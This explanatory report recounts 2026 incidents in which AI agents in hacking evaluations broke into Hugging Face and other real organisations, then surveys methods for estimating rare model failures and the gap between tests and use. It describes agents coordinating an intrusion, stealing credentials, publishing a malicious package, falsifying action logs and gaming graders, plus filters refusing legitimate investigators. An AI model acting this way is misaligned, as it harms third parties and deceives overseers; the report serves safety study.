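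On 10 July an agent found and shared login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. The next morning it made one of the company's servers disclose internal data. At about 16:00 UTC another agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. From that server, the agents gained administrator-level access to several parts of the company's systems in under 13 hours.

About 700 agents took part. METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began quickly joined. In their reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected the attack to help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

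At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time, including all eleven that METR had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Nobody has explained why, though METR suspects that some outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

### Who noticed first

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, through a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company made the intrusion public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents but states that the company did not know which model the system used.

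The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alarm flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI, where agents were by then also breaking into the company's research systems. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked the credentials after the attack, and OpenAI learned from this that it was responsible, as the programmer Simon Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

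OpenAI published a first account on 21 July, ten days after an agent first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. For most of those ten days, Hugging Face was investigating without knowing who the attacker was, and OpenAI, which could have identified it, was not looking.

### What Hugging Face lost

OpenAI reports that its agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials for several of its internal services and downloaded four private code repositories. The damage to Hugging Face's customers seems to have been small. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to concern hacking exercises, though they also read some technical records of searches. Hugging Face found no tampering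 with the models and datasets it offers to the public.

The company still had to rebuild compromised machines, replace credentials, hire forensic specialists and have staff work around the clock. It had no part in OpenAI's test, so any of these costs that OpenAI does not repay are an externality. The agents also took over an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base for the attack. The trouble this caused the customer is also an externality.

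Other developers' safeguards made the clean-up harder through the kind of wrongful refusals described earlier. When Hugging Face asked leading commercial models to analyse the attacker's commands, the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines.

### Where the two investigations differ

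OpenAI and METR agree on what happened but not on why the agents attacked. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to their exercises, and Hugging Face agrees. METR found that they mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked, since many were already sure that their exercises had no solution. METR's explanation fits the messages better, because the agents already had a way to calculate the flags. The difference matters to developers because better protection for the answers would remove only the motive that OpenAI describes.

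OpenAI's and METR's investigations also differ on whether the agents falsified the record of their actions. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found that agents had falsified the record in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it read, by making it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. All the cases it found were small trials. Both investigations concluded that the agents were trying to fool the automatic grader and showed little or no interest in fooling people, but a false record also misleads people who read it.

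OpenAI says the agents "successfully completed" their objectives, whereas METR reports that they never found a general way to fool the grader. Both statements can be true if OpenAI is referring to the break-in itself and METR to the agents' reason for breaking in.

OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation, which did not cover the events in May, the later damage to OpenAI's systems or how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could also redact confidential information, although METR writes that nothing important was withheld except where noted. The investigators had six days on site and far more material than they could read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. METR noticed no deliberate deception by them but could not rule it out.

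### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes how its Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises, beginning in April. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the exercises. The models ran without the filters and monitoring that protect Anthropic's products, though they had been through its safety training.

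In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and instead attacked a real company with the same name. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on.

In its exercise, Claude Mythos 5 read instructions for employees of a fictional company to install a software package that did not exist. It published a malicious package under that name, as human attackers can do with package names that models invent. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real computers. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. Early on, Claude had reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because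 the computers gave the year as 2026.

A third model, used for internal research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic found these three cases, which involved six runs in total, by reviewing 141,006 runs. But the review missed a batch of transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered an outside system. Anthropic had held the record of this case for about seven months without noticing it. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and, according to SecurityWeek, found no others as serious.

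### The AI Security Institute's runs

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities. In late July it ran hacking challenges 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, or 8%, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

The conditions were unusual here too. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the institute had disabled some of the developers' safeguards, deliberately given the agents internet access and not told them what they were forbidden to do there. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the institute had switched off the classifiers that prevent the model from being misused for hacking.

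In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get the maintainer of a real software project to accept code. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the maintainer rejected it, and that the institute called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically told to. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's finding that the attempts failed and, as far as it knows, did no harm. General network monitoring revealed the activity, and the institute contained it within about an hour of discovery.

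| Who ran the test | When agents acted | When the tester found out | When the public learned | How agents got online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Broke through the package store |
| Anthropic, three cases | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Connection left open by mistake |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | September | Connection left open |
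| AISI | 25–28 July | About 28 July | By 5 August | The institute gave them access |

These are only cases that the testers found and disclosed. Warnings can also spread slowly, as the institute began its runs four days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked an outside company.

### Unpredicted behaviour or poor containment?

The attack by OpenAI's agents was possible only because the agents persisted with impossible exercises and the barrier around them had a hole. Agents that gave up would not have looked for the hole, and a store with no route to the outside would have stopped even a determined agent. It therefore makes little sense to divide the blame between the two by percentage. It is more useful to ask what the people in charge already knew.

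By 7 July OpenAI knew that agents could cheat to earn a reward, which is an old problem, and its incident team had just found that agents in this same evaluation had taken over the package store. OpenAI had fixed the flaws those agents used, but it had not changed the agents. OpenAI writes that the research model had been trained during the weeks when agents could use the earlier message board, and that training had sometimes rewarded this kind of improvised contact. The model therefore still had the habit of looking for a message board after the earlier one was erased.

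OpenAI could have kept the test offline until it had a stronger barrier, even though nobody could have predicted the next flaw, which agent would find it or what the target would be. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI considers the attack a failure of alignment as much as of security. It was also a failure of monitoring, since people saw the behaviour in May and June and did not stop it.

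OpenAI calls the attack the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". That fairly describes how agents came to be on the board. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, only 6% of them ever used the board. But nearly all the agents already there when the attack began took part in it. An average over all the agents would hide this, and so would any test that ran them one at a time. The formula given earlier for correlated failures is especially relevant when agents can talk to each other, because one agent's discovery leads to failures in hundreds of others.

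In Anthropic's cases, misconfiguration played a much larger part. Checking the connection before the test would have prevented the break-ins, which Anthropic considers closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Misconfiguration reasonably explains how the models got online and why they at first mistook real companies for fictional ones, but it explains less well why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic notes that its newest model behaved best, but rightly treats this as only a hint, because it had just three cases, each with a different exercise.

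The institute chose to put its agents online and relied on them to infer the limits of the exercise, so neither a broken barrier nor a connection left open by mistake explains its runs. In 10 of 122 runs, at least one agent did something the institute counted as unsanctioned, which is a poor record for a test that could reach real people. A list of forbidden actions might have helped, but blocking every address the challenge didn't require would have been more reliable.

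### What the tests suggest about ordinary use

These results may not hold for the agents that companies use every day, because the testers had asked for hacking, removed safeguards and, in OpenAI's case, let agents work for days on exercises that may have had no solution. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised systems outside its task during ExploitGym. The rate could fall to less than a hundredth when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's commercial products. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs OpenAI checked. These findings are preliminary and OpenAI has an interest in them, but they are what one would expect from additional layers of control.

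A behaviour still matters after a hundredfold reduction when millions of people use a product. If the rate on difficult tasks fell from a hypothetical 5% to 0.05%, one in 2,000 would still go wrong. The reduction also depends on safeguards outside the model, so anyone who runs a model without them loses their protection.

The best evidence that the problem extends beyond hacking tests comes from OpenAI's training records. The agent that first attacked the package store in May was trying to fill in a spreadsheet. Another had to publish a post with a particular time on a practice social network, but the page had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, gave itself full control of the computer and changed the time. Ordinary office work has many such obstacles, including missing files, expired passwords and instructions that nobody can carry out. If the furniture company's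 agent lacked permission to open an order, it should tell a member of staff. The OpenAI cases suggest that some training makes an agent more likely to look for a way around the restriction instead.

These incidents do not show how often AI agents break into outside systems in ordinary use. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine which training runs reinforced this behaviour and whether agents would have gone further in other circumstances. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

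### How unreliable agents carried out a long attack

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, gave little reason to expect that agents would keep up an attack like this for days only five months later. Bengio and colleagues estimated that agents could reliably complete coding tasks of about half an hour, and judged that AI systems could not yet escape human control.

Part of the explanation is that models had improved. But reliability on a single task is also a poor measure of what a large group can do. Suppose an attack has five stages, and an agent has a one in 1,000 chance of getting through each. A single agent would succeed once in 10¹⁵ attempts. If 1,200 agents try each stage independently and share any success, the chance that at least one gets through a stage is

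1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

and the chance that the group completes all five is 0.70⁵, or about 17%. The figures are invented, and real agents repeat each other's mistakes. Still, the calculation shows why sharing matters so much. An agent that fails costs the group almost nothing, while a success gives every other agent a new starting point. METR concluded that the group reached several goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

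The agents were trying to score well on a test, and OpenAI could still shut them down, so the attack was not the kind of escape that Bengio and colleagues had in mind. But the shutdown took some time. OpenAI's staff reported by 23 July that they had stopped all work involving the research model and related models, and on 29 July they found and shut down one more version.

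## How much can a test say about rare failures?

The agents in OpenAI's tests broke the rules often enough for investigators to count the cases. Many failures that harm third parties are much rarer, and a test of ordinary size will probably not produce any. A test without failures still puts an upper limit on how often they happen, but that limit is higher than many people expect. Since 2025 researchers have found ways to learn more from a limited number of trials, mainly by measuring how likely a model was to fail in trials where it did not.

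### What a clean test shows

Suppose the furniture company sends its agent 1,000 test messages and finds no leaked address. If each reply leaks an address with probability p, and the replies are independent, the chance of a clean test is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The company can work out how high p would have to be for a clean test of n messages to have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

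The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 1,000 messages the limit is 0.3%, so the company cannot rule out 3,000 leaks in a million replies. It would need about three million trials without a leak to bring the limit down to one in a million.

The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero. But a fairly bad agent would also usually pass. An agent that leaks an address in one reply out of 10,000 has a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 messages without a leak. The company would then release it and could expect about 20 leaks in the next 200,000 messages.

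Heavy use makes rare failures likely, just as repeated attempts make a jailbreak likely. A failure with a probability of one in a million has a 63% chance of happening at least once in a million uses. ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*). At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 2,500 times a day.

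Many tests also contain fewer independent trials than they seem to. If the company runs each of 50 messages 20 times, it gets 1,000 replies but has tested only 50 messages. The limit on the share of messages that confuse the agent is then 3/50, or 6%. If agents will work in groups, as those that attacked Hugging Face did, testing them one at a time provides no trials of the group.

### Measuring how close a model comes to failing

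An ordinary test records a harmless reply as a pass, whether the same query would get a harmful reply one time in a hundred or almost never. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) instead measures each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a reply to that query shows a given behaviour. If six of 1,000 replies to the same query leak an address, the estimated elicitation probability is 0.6%.

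Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* how much a test can miss when it samples only one reply per request. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around refusals. An automatic grader judged one reply per request at temperature zero, and then 10,000 replies per request at temperature 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful reply, 10,000 attempts |
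|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe after one attempt per request, but not after 10,000. Even a request that never got a harmful reply may still be unsafe. By the rule of three, 10,000 attempts without a harmful reply give a 95% upper bound of about 0.03% on the rate of harmful replies.

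### Forecasting the worst query

The more queries people send, the more dangerous the worst of them is likely to be. The highest elicitation probability among 100 queries is typically one that only 1 in 100 of all queries reach, while among 100,000 queries it is one that only 1 in 100,000 reach. Jones and colleagues try to forecast the highest probability among 100,000 queries from a far smaller test, which probably won't include any query that reaches it.

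They begin by estimating the elicitation probability p of every query in the test. They then convert each p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

using natural logarithms. The score rises with p, and it spreads out the small probabilities that would otherwise all sit close to zero. Next they take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. They fit a straight line through the ten points and extend it to rarer queries.

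If Q is the score that only one query in n exceeds, the line has the equation

log(1/n) = aQ + b

Since log(1/n) = −log n, this gives

Q = −(log n + b)/a

(The paper's equation has a minus sign before b, which seems to be a mistake.) Reversing the conversion turns the forecast score back into a probability: p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

In an invented example, the top query in a test of 100 scores −2.0, and the top query in a test of 1,000 scores −1.5. The line through these two points has a = −4.6 and b = −13.8, and every tenfold increase in the number of queries adds 0.5 to the top score.

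| Query | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 (measured) | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| Top 1 in 1,000 (measured) | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| Top 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −0.5 | 19% |

No query in the test produced the behaviour in much more than 1% of attempts, but the forecast is that one query in 100,000 will produce it in about 20% of attempts.

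*Extreme value theory* gives a reason to expect a straight line. Engineers use this branch of statistics to estimate the highest flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the chance of exceeding a high value x is roughly exp(−(x − μ)/β), where μ and β are constants. The logarithm of that chance is −x/β + μ/β, a straight line in x.

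Jones and colleagues argue by analogy with the scaling laws for training that elicitation scores belong to the Gumbel type, but they do not prove it. The case for the method therefore depends mostly on how accurate its forecasts are. A line fitted to ten points is also sensitive to chance. If the top query in 1,000 had scored −1.6 instead of −1.5 (a probability of 0.7% instead of 1.1%), the forecast for the top query in 100,000 would have been 11% instead of 19%.

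### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote up to 100,000 queries about each substance. The researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast what would happen with 10,000 to 90,000. To save computing time, they mostly calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, instead of sampling replies.

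They compared the straight line with a simpler *log-normal* method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary queries determine its forecast for extreme ones. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
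| Chance of at least one harmful output (from 1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The second row concerns the probability of a telling keyword instead of the whole sentence. The third row accounts for many small risks adding up. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.003%, the chance of at least one harmful output is 95%.

An average error of 1.7 means that forecasts of the worst query were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average. Yet 72% of them came within a factor of ten, so the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The method therefore usually gives a useful answer but is sometimes wildly wrong. For misuse forecasts that went from 900 queries to 90,000, Jones and colleagues report that 86% came within a factor of ten.

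The straight-line method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, and the log-normal method did so 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release a model it should have held back.

Calculating the probability of one sentence misses other wordings that give the same information. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled 100 or 500 replies to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for keywords. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 for the assumption that the worst query in use would be no worse than the worst in the test. When no test query succeeded more than half the time but a later query did, the method predicted this 75% of the time. This is the most encouraging result for practical use, although the forecasts covered at most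 10,000 queries.

The method also worked for behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions, such as whether it would resist being shut down for an update. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were wrong by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's choice between two options may not reliably predict what it would do as an agent.

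"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" suggests that developers could keep measuring the highest elicitation probability after release. A developer that saw it rising could restrict the model before the first serious failure. A count of incidents can't give this warning, because it stays at zero until someone is harmed.

### Estimating small probabilities with fewer samples

The experiment with 313 requests took more than three million replies for each model. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of replies needed with *importance sampling*, an established technique for estimating the probability of rare events. They make an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, sample replies from the copy, and correct the estimate for the alteration.

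For example, suppose the original model gives a harmful reply to some request once in 10,000 attempts, and the copy gives one once in ten. A sample of 500 replies from the copy will contain about 50 harmful ones. If each of these is 1,000 times as likely to come from the copy as from the original, it counts as a thousandth of a failure. The total is 0.05 failures in 500 replies, or one in 10,000, which is the right answer. With 500 replies from the original, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no failure at all. For k replies x₁ to xₖ from the copy, the general formula is

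estimated risk = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × P_original(xᵢ) / P_copy(xᵢ)

where h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other.

Angell and colleagues make the copy by shifting the model's activations while it writes. A strong shift produces many harmful replies, but the original may hardly ever write those replies, and then the estimates vary widely from one sample to the next. The researchers therefore look for settings that keep the copy's failures similar to the original's.

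On the 313 requests, estimates from 1,000 altered samples generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones. Overall, Angell and colleagues report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples and can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. They also tested it on harmless but leading questions, where the failure was sycophancy or hallucination. It saved the most samples on sycophancy, which was the rarer failure.

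Because the estimates took less compute, the team could measure how wording affects rare failures. Grok-3 paraphrased 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, with no attempt to trick the models. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B was about one in 7 million in the original wording and one in 700 in the worst paraphrase. The smallest estimates are too low to check by ordinary sampling, but such sampling does support the general pattern. In 100 ordinary replies per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of a set of original requests and to 61% of their worst paraphrases. So even if average test scores vary little with wording, as earlier research on newer models suggests, the risk of a rare failure can vary greatly.

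A developer therefore needs estimates for many queries to predict what users will encounter. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the paraphrased requests to predict the worst risks among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This test was probably easier than real use, because a random split puts paraphrases of the same request in both groups. Unlike the straight line of Jones and colleagues, the calculation also cannot forecast a risk higher than any in the sample. Angell and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, using theirs to estimate the elicitation probabilities and the line to extend them to more queries.

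### Checks by other researchers

Liu and colleagues compared their own method with that of Angell and colleagues. Liu's method generates many replies in parallel, pauses at intervals, copies the unfinished replies that seem likely to end in a failure and drops some of the others. It adjusts the weight of each reply so that the estimate stays correct on average, and it does not need an altered model. With 1,024 samples on Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over five runs, the errors were as follows.

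| Type of harmful request | True rate (from 10,000 samples) | Error, Angell and colleagues | Error, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 31% | 14% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 44% | 16% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 129% | 26% |

The older method's poor results may show mainly that it is hard to set up well. The altered copy is supposed to produce harmful replies more often than the original model, but in the first two rows it produced them less often. Failures this common also don't need a special method. Five ordinary samples of 1,024 replies would contain about 130 cases of disinformation and would probably give a more accurate estimate than either method did.

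Such methods are most needed for much rarer failures, but it is hard to check whether they work on them. Estimating a probability to within about 10% takes about 100 observed failures, which means roughly 10¹¹ ordinary runs if the failure has a probability of one in a billion. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using events whose true probability could be calculated in another way, mostly the appearance of a particular token in the output. The paper's method changes the model's parameters instead of its activations. For events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even after counting the computation needed to alter the model.

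This is impressive for events so rare, but the models were small (about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters), and a token is much easier to define than a harm. Yang and colleagues also describe a weakness that affects every method of this kind. If a model can fail in two equally likely ways and the altered copy produces only one of them, most estimates will be half the true risk, and nothing in the sampled replies will show that a failure is missing.

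### What the estimates take for granted

Jones and colleagues assume that the queries in use come from the same source as the queries in the test and differ only in number. In practice, users find new purposes for a model, and a model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently in the test than in use. Attackers also learn from each refusal, so they may find in 50 tries a dangerous query that random sampling would take millions of tries to find.

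When failures are rare, most of an automatic grader's alarms can be false. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, and the true failure rate is one in a million, then about 100 of every 101 alarms are false. Importance sampling can make this worse. In the example with the altered copy, a real failure counts as a thousandth of a failure, but a wrongly flagged harmless reply counts as slightly more than one. A single false alarm among the 500 replies would raise the estimate from one in 10,000 to about 23 in 10,000. Someone should therefore read the replies that contribute most to an estimate, which is feasible because there are usually few of them.

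The evidence comes from older or smaller models, and mostly from single replies by models that do not write a chain of thought. Jones and colleagues did not forecast beyond about 1,000 times the size of the test, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would have cost too much. The method from Angell and colleagues requires the model's parameters, so outside researchers cannot use it on most commercial models unless the developer cooperates. They describe a way to extend it to long conversations but have not tested this. No one has yet shown that these methods work for agents such as those that attacked Hugging Face.

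### Harm to third parties

All these methods estimate how often a failure happens, but the harm to third parties also depends on how severe the failure is. The graders mostly answer yes or no. Angell and colleagues used a grader with five levels for harmful requests, but the levels measure how much a reply would help a criminal, not how much anyone would suffer, and the researchers reduced them to two. Invented figures for the furniture company show how much an estimate of frequency alone can leave out.

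| Failure | Rate | Damage each time | Expected damage per million messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong delivery date | 1 in 100 | $5 | $50,000 |
| Address sent to a harmless stranger | 1 in 100,000 | $500 | $5,000 |
| Address sent to a violent former husband | 1 in 100 million | $5 million | $50,000 |

The last failure matters as much as the first, although it is a million times rarer. By the rule of three, the company would need 300 million clean trials to show that this failure occurs no more than once in 100 million messages. After 1,000 clean trials, it could conclude only that the expected damage from such cases is below $15,000 per message, a limit too high to be useful.

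The company would do better to estimate the rate of leaks from tests and the share of dangerous recipients from other sources, such as crime statistics. It can do this because whether a leaked address reaches someone dangerous doesn't depend on the model. If one leak in 100,000 messages and one dangerous recipient in 1,000 are reasonable guesses, multiplying them gives the figure in the table. This works only if the two are independent. They aren't when a violent man writes to the company to find out where his former wife lives, because his message makes both a leak and a dangerous recipient more likely.

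The methods may suit leaks of personal data rather well, because a leak has a precise definition. The company could put invented addresses into its test records and calculate how likely the agent is to write one of them in reply to each message, as Jones and colleagues did with their harmful sentences. It could then extrapolate to a year's messages. The methods are harder to apply to false statements about people, because a model can word the same accusation in many ways and a grader has to know that it is untrue.

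Elicitation probabilities also describe a third party's situation better than an average does. Suppose a search engine's summaries defame someone in one search out of a million, but in half of all searches for Wolf River Electric (invented figures again). The average would look excellent, but the company would still lose customers. A test for this kind of harm has to include queries about many people and firms, including obscure ones, and report the worst results as well as the mean.

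Developers will not always know beforehand which harms to look for. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of widening the definition of a failure after the sampling is over. In an experiment on a small story-writing model, they lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic. Estimates that reused the old samples from the method of Angell and colleagues were 58% off, because the altered copy had concentrated on the original kind of failure. The best versions of Liu and colleagues' method stayed within about 2%. Being able to reuse samples this accurately is useful when a victim's complaint reveals a kind of harm that nobody had listed.

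Even the choice of estimation method can favour one party over another. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared ways of estimating very small probabilities in models with one to four layers. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, the paper's new method did best on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, an older method could do better because it tended to estimate too high. An overestimate would lead the furniture company to hold back harmless replies, which hurts its own business, while an underestimate would lead to unexpected leaks, which mostly harm people like the woman with the chair. Without outside pressure, the company therefore has a reason to prefer the method that gives lower estimates.

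## Why do models behave differently in tests and in use?

Forecasts of rare failures assume that test queries resemble the queries in use and that the model treats both alike, but often neither is true. Researchers call the difference between test results before release and what happens afterwards the *evaluation gap*. Running more trials of the same test doesn't close this gap, because it only gives a more precise estimate of how the model behaves in that test. Bengio and colleagues write that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

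### Tests that measure something else

A test is *valid* if its score reflects what people use it to judge. In medicine, for example, a nurse who sorts patients by urgency has to decide what to ask a frightened person who mentions only half of her symptoms, and when to stop asking. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) points out that the usual medical benchmarks instead supply a complete history written by experts and a fixed list of possible answers.

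Accuracy scores also count all errors equally. Suppose two models each sort 1,000 patients, of whom 20 are dangerously ill, and each makes 30 mistakes, so both score 97% (invented figures). One model sends 30 healthy people to hospital, while the other sends ten healthy people to hospital and all 20 dangerously ill patients home.

Few studies use data from real patient care. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) cites a review of 519 studies, of which only 5% did. One exception is *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), in which a British government team tested a system on real patient records. The system's information about the medicines was usually adequate. Most of its failures concerned context, so an exam about medicines would probably not have revealed them. For instance, the system applied a standard guideline without adjusting it to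 the patient, or made wrong assumptions about how the health service works.

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) attributes the gap between test and use to unstated assumptions about use rather than poor test design. That distinction is partly verbal, since a test that supplies complete patient histories can be well designed for measuring knowledge but not triage. Still, a written list of the assumptions behind a score would help a hospital check whether they hold for its own patients.

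### Users who differ from the test's

A model can be capable of answering a question correctly and still not help the person who asks it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* describes a randomised trial with 1,298 people. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out, and participants had to identify the possible condition and decide what to do. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group could use any source they liked.

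| | Model alone | People using the model |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | below 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | below 44.2% |

The people with a model did no better than the control group. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the trial, the models' answers changed greatly with details such as whether the headache had come on "suddenly". The models also often mixed good and poor recommendations, which people struggled with.

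The researchers tried to forecast these failures with multiple-choice benchmarks and with simulated patients, and neither method worked. The study's participants were acting out a scenario and weren't ill, and its models are old, so a newer model may ask better questions. But the failure of the simulated patients still matters for current practice, because developers like to use them in place of people.

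Models can also look better in real use than in tests. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, examined a mental-health chatbot with several layers of safeguards. On published tests about suicide and self-harm, it produced harmful content in 0.4% to 11.27% of cases, depending on the test. In 20,000 real conversations, clinicians found no case of suicide risk where the chatbot failed to offer crisis resources, but they found three mentions of self-harm that it didn't respond to properly. These rates are hard to compare, because the tests consist of risky messages and most real conversations probably contain none. Four of the six researchers work for the chatbot's vendor, Slingshot AI.

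### Changes made after the test

After developers test a model, other companies give it new instructions, new tools and a new tone of voice, and even the tone can affect how it behaves. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote replies from real chatbot conversations in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same. They fine-tuned five models on these replies and compared them with the original models on questions about medicine, trivia, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

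The warm versions made more errors on all four sets. The increase ranged from 4.9 percentage points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine, and averaged 7.4. It was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study, most models confirm that the idea that coughing prevents a heart attack is a hoax, but a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response".

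Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on cold, concise versions of the replies to check whether any extra training would have had the same effect. The change in error rates ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease. Warmth therefore seems to be the cause, though the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways.

On MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, the school mathematics test, the warm models scored about as well as the originals, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A developer who ran only these tests would have seen almost nothing wrong. But the medical questions also came from a popular benchmark, and the problem appeared there even when the user didn't express sadness. The study therefore shows that standard tests can detect such changes, but that a developer has to rerun a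 wide range of them after a change that looks cosmetic.

The companies that make such changes often have no plan for retesting. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), found that merely instructing two models to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. The furniture company could do this by adding a sentence to its agent's instructions. The researchers also warned that current rules focus on testing before release and neglect what customers do to a model later.

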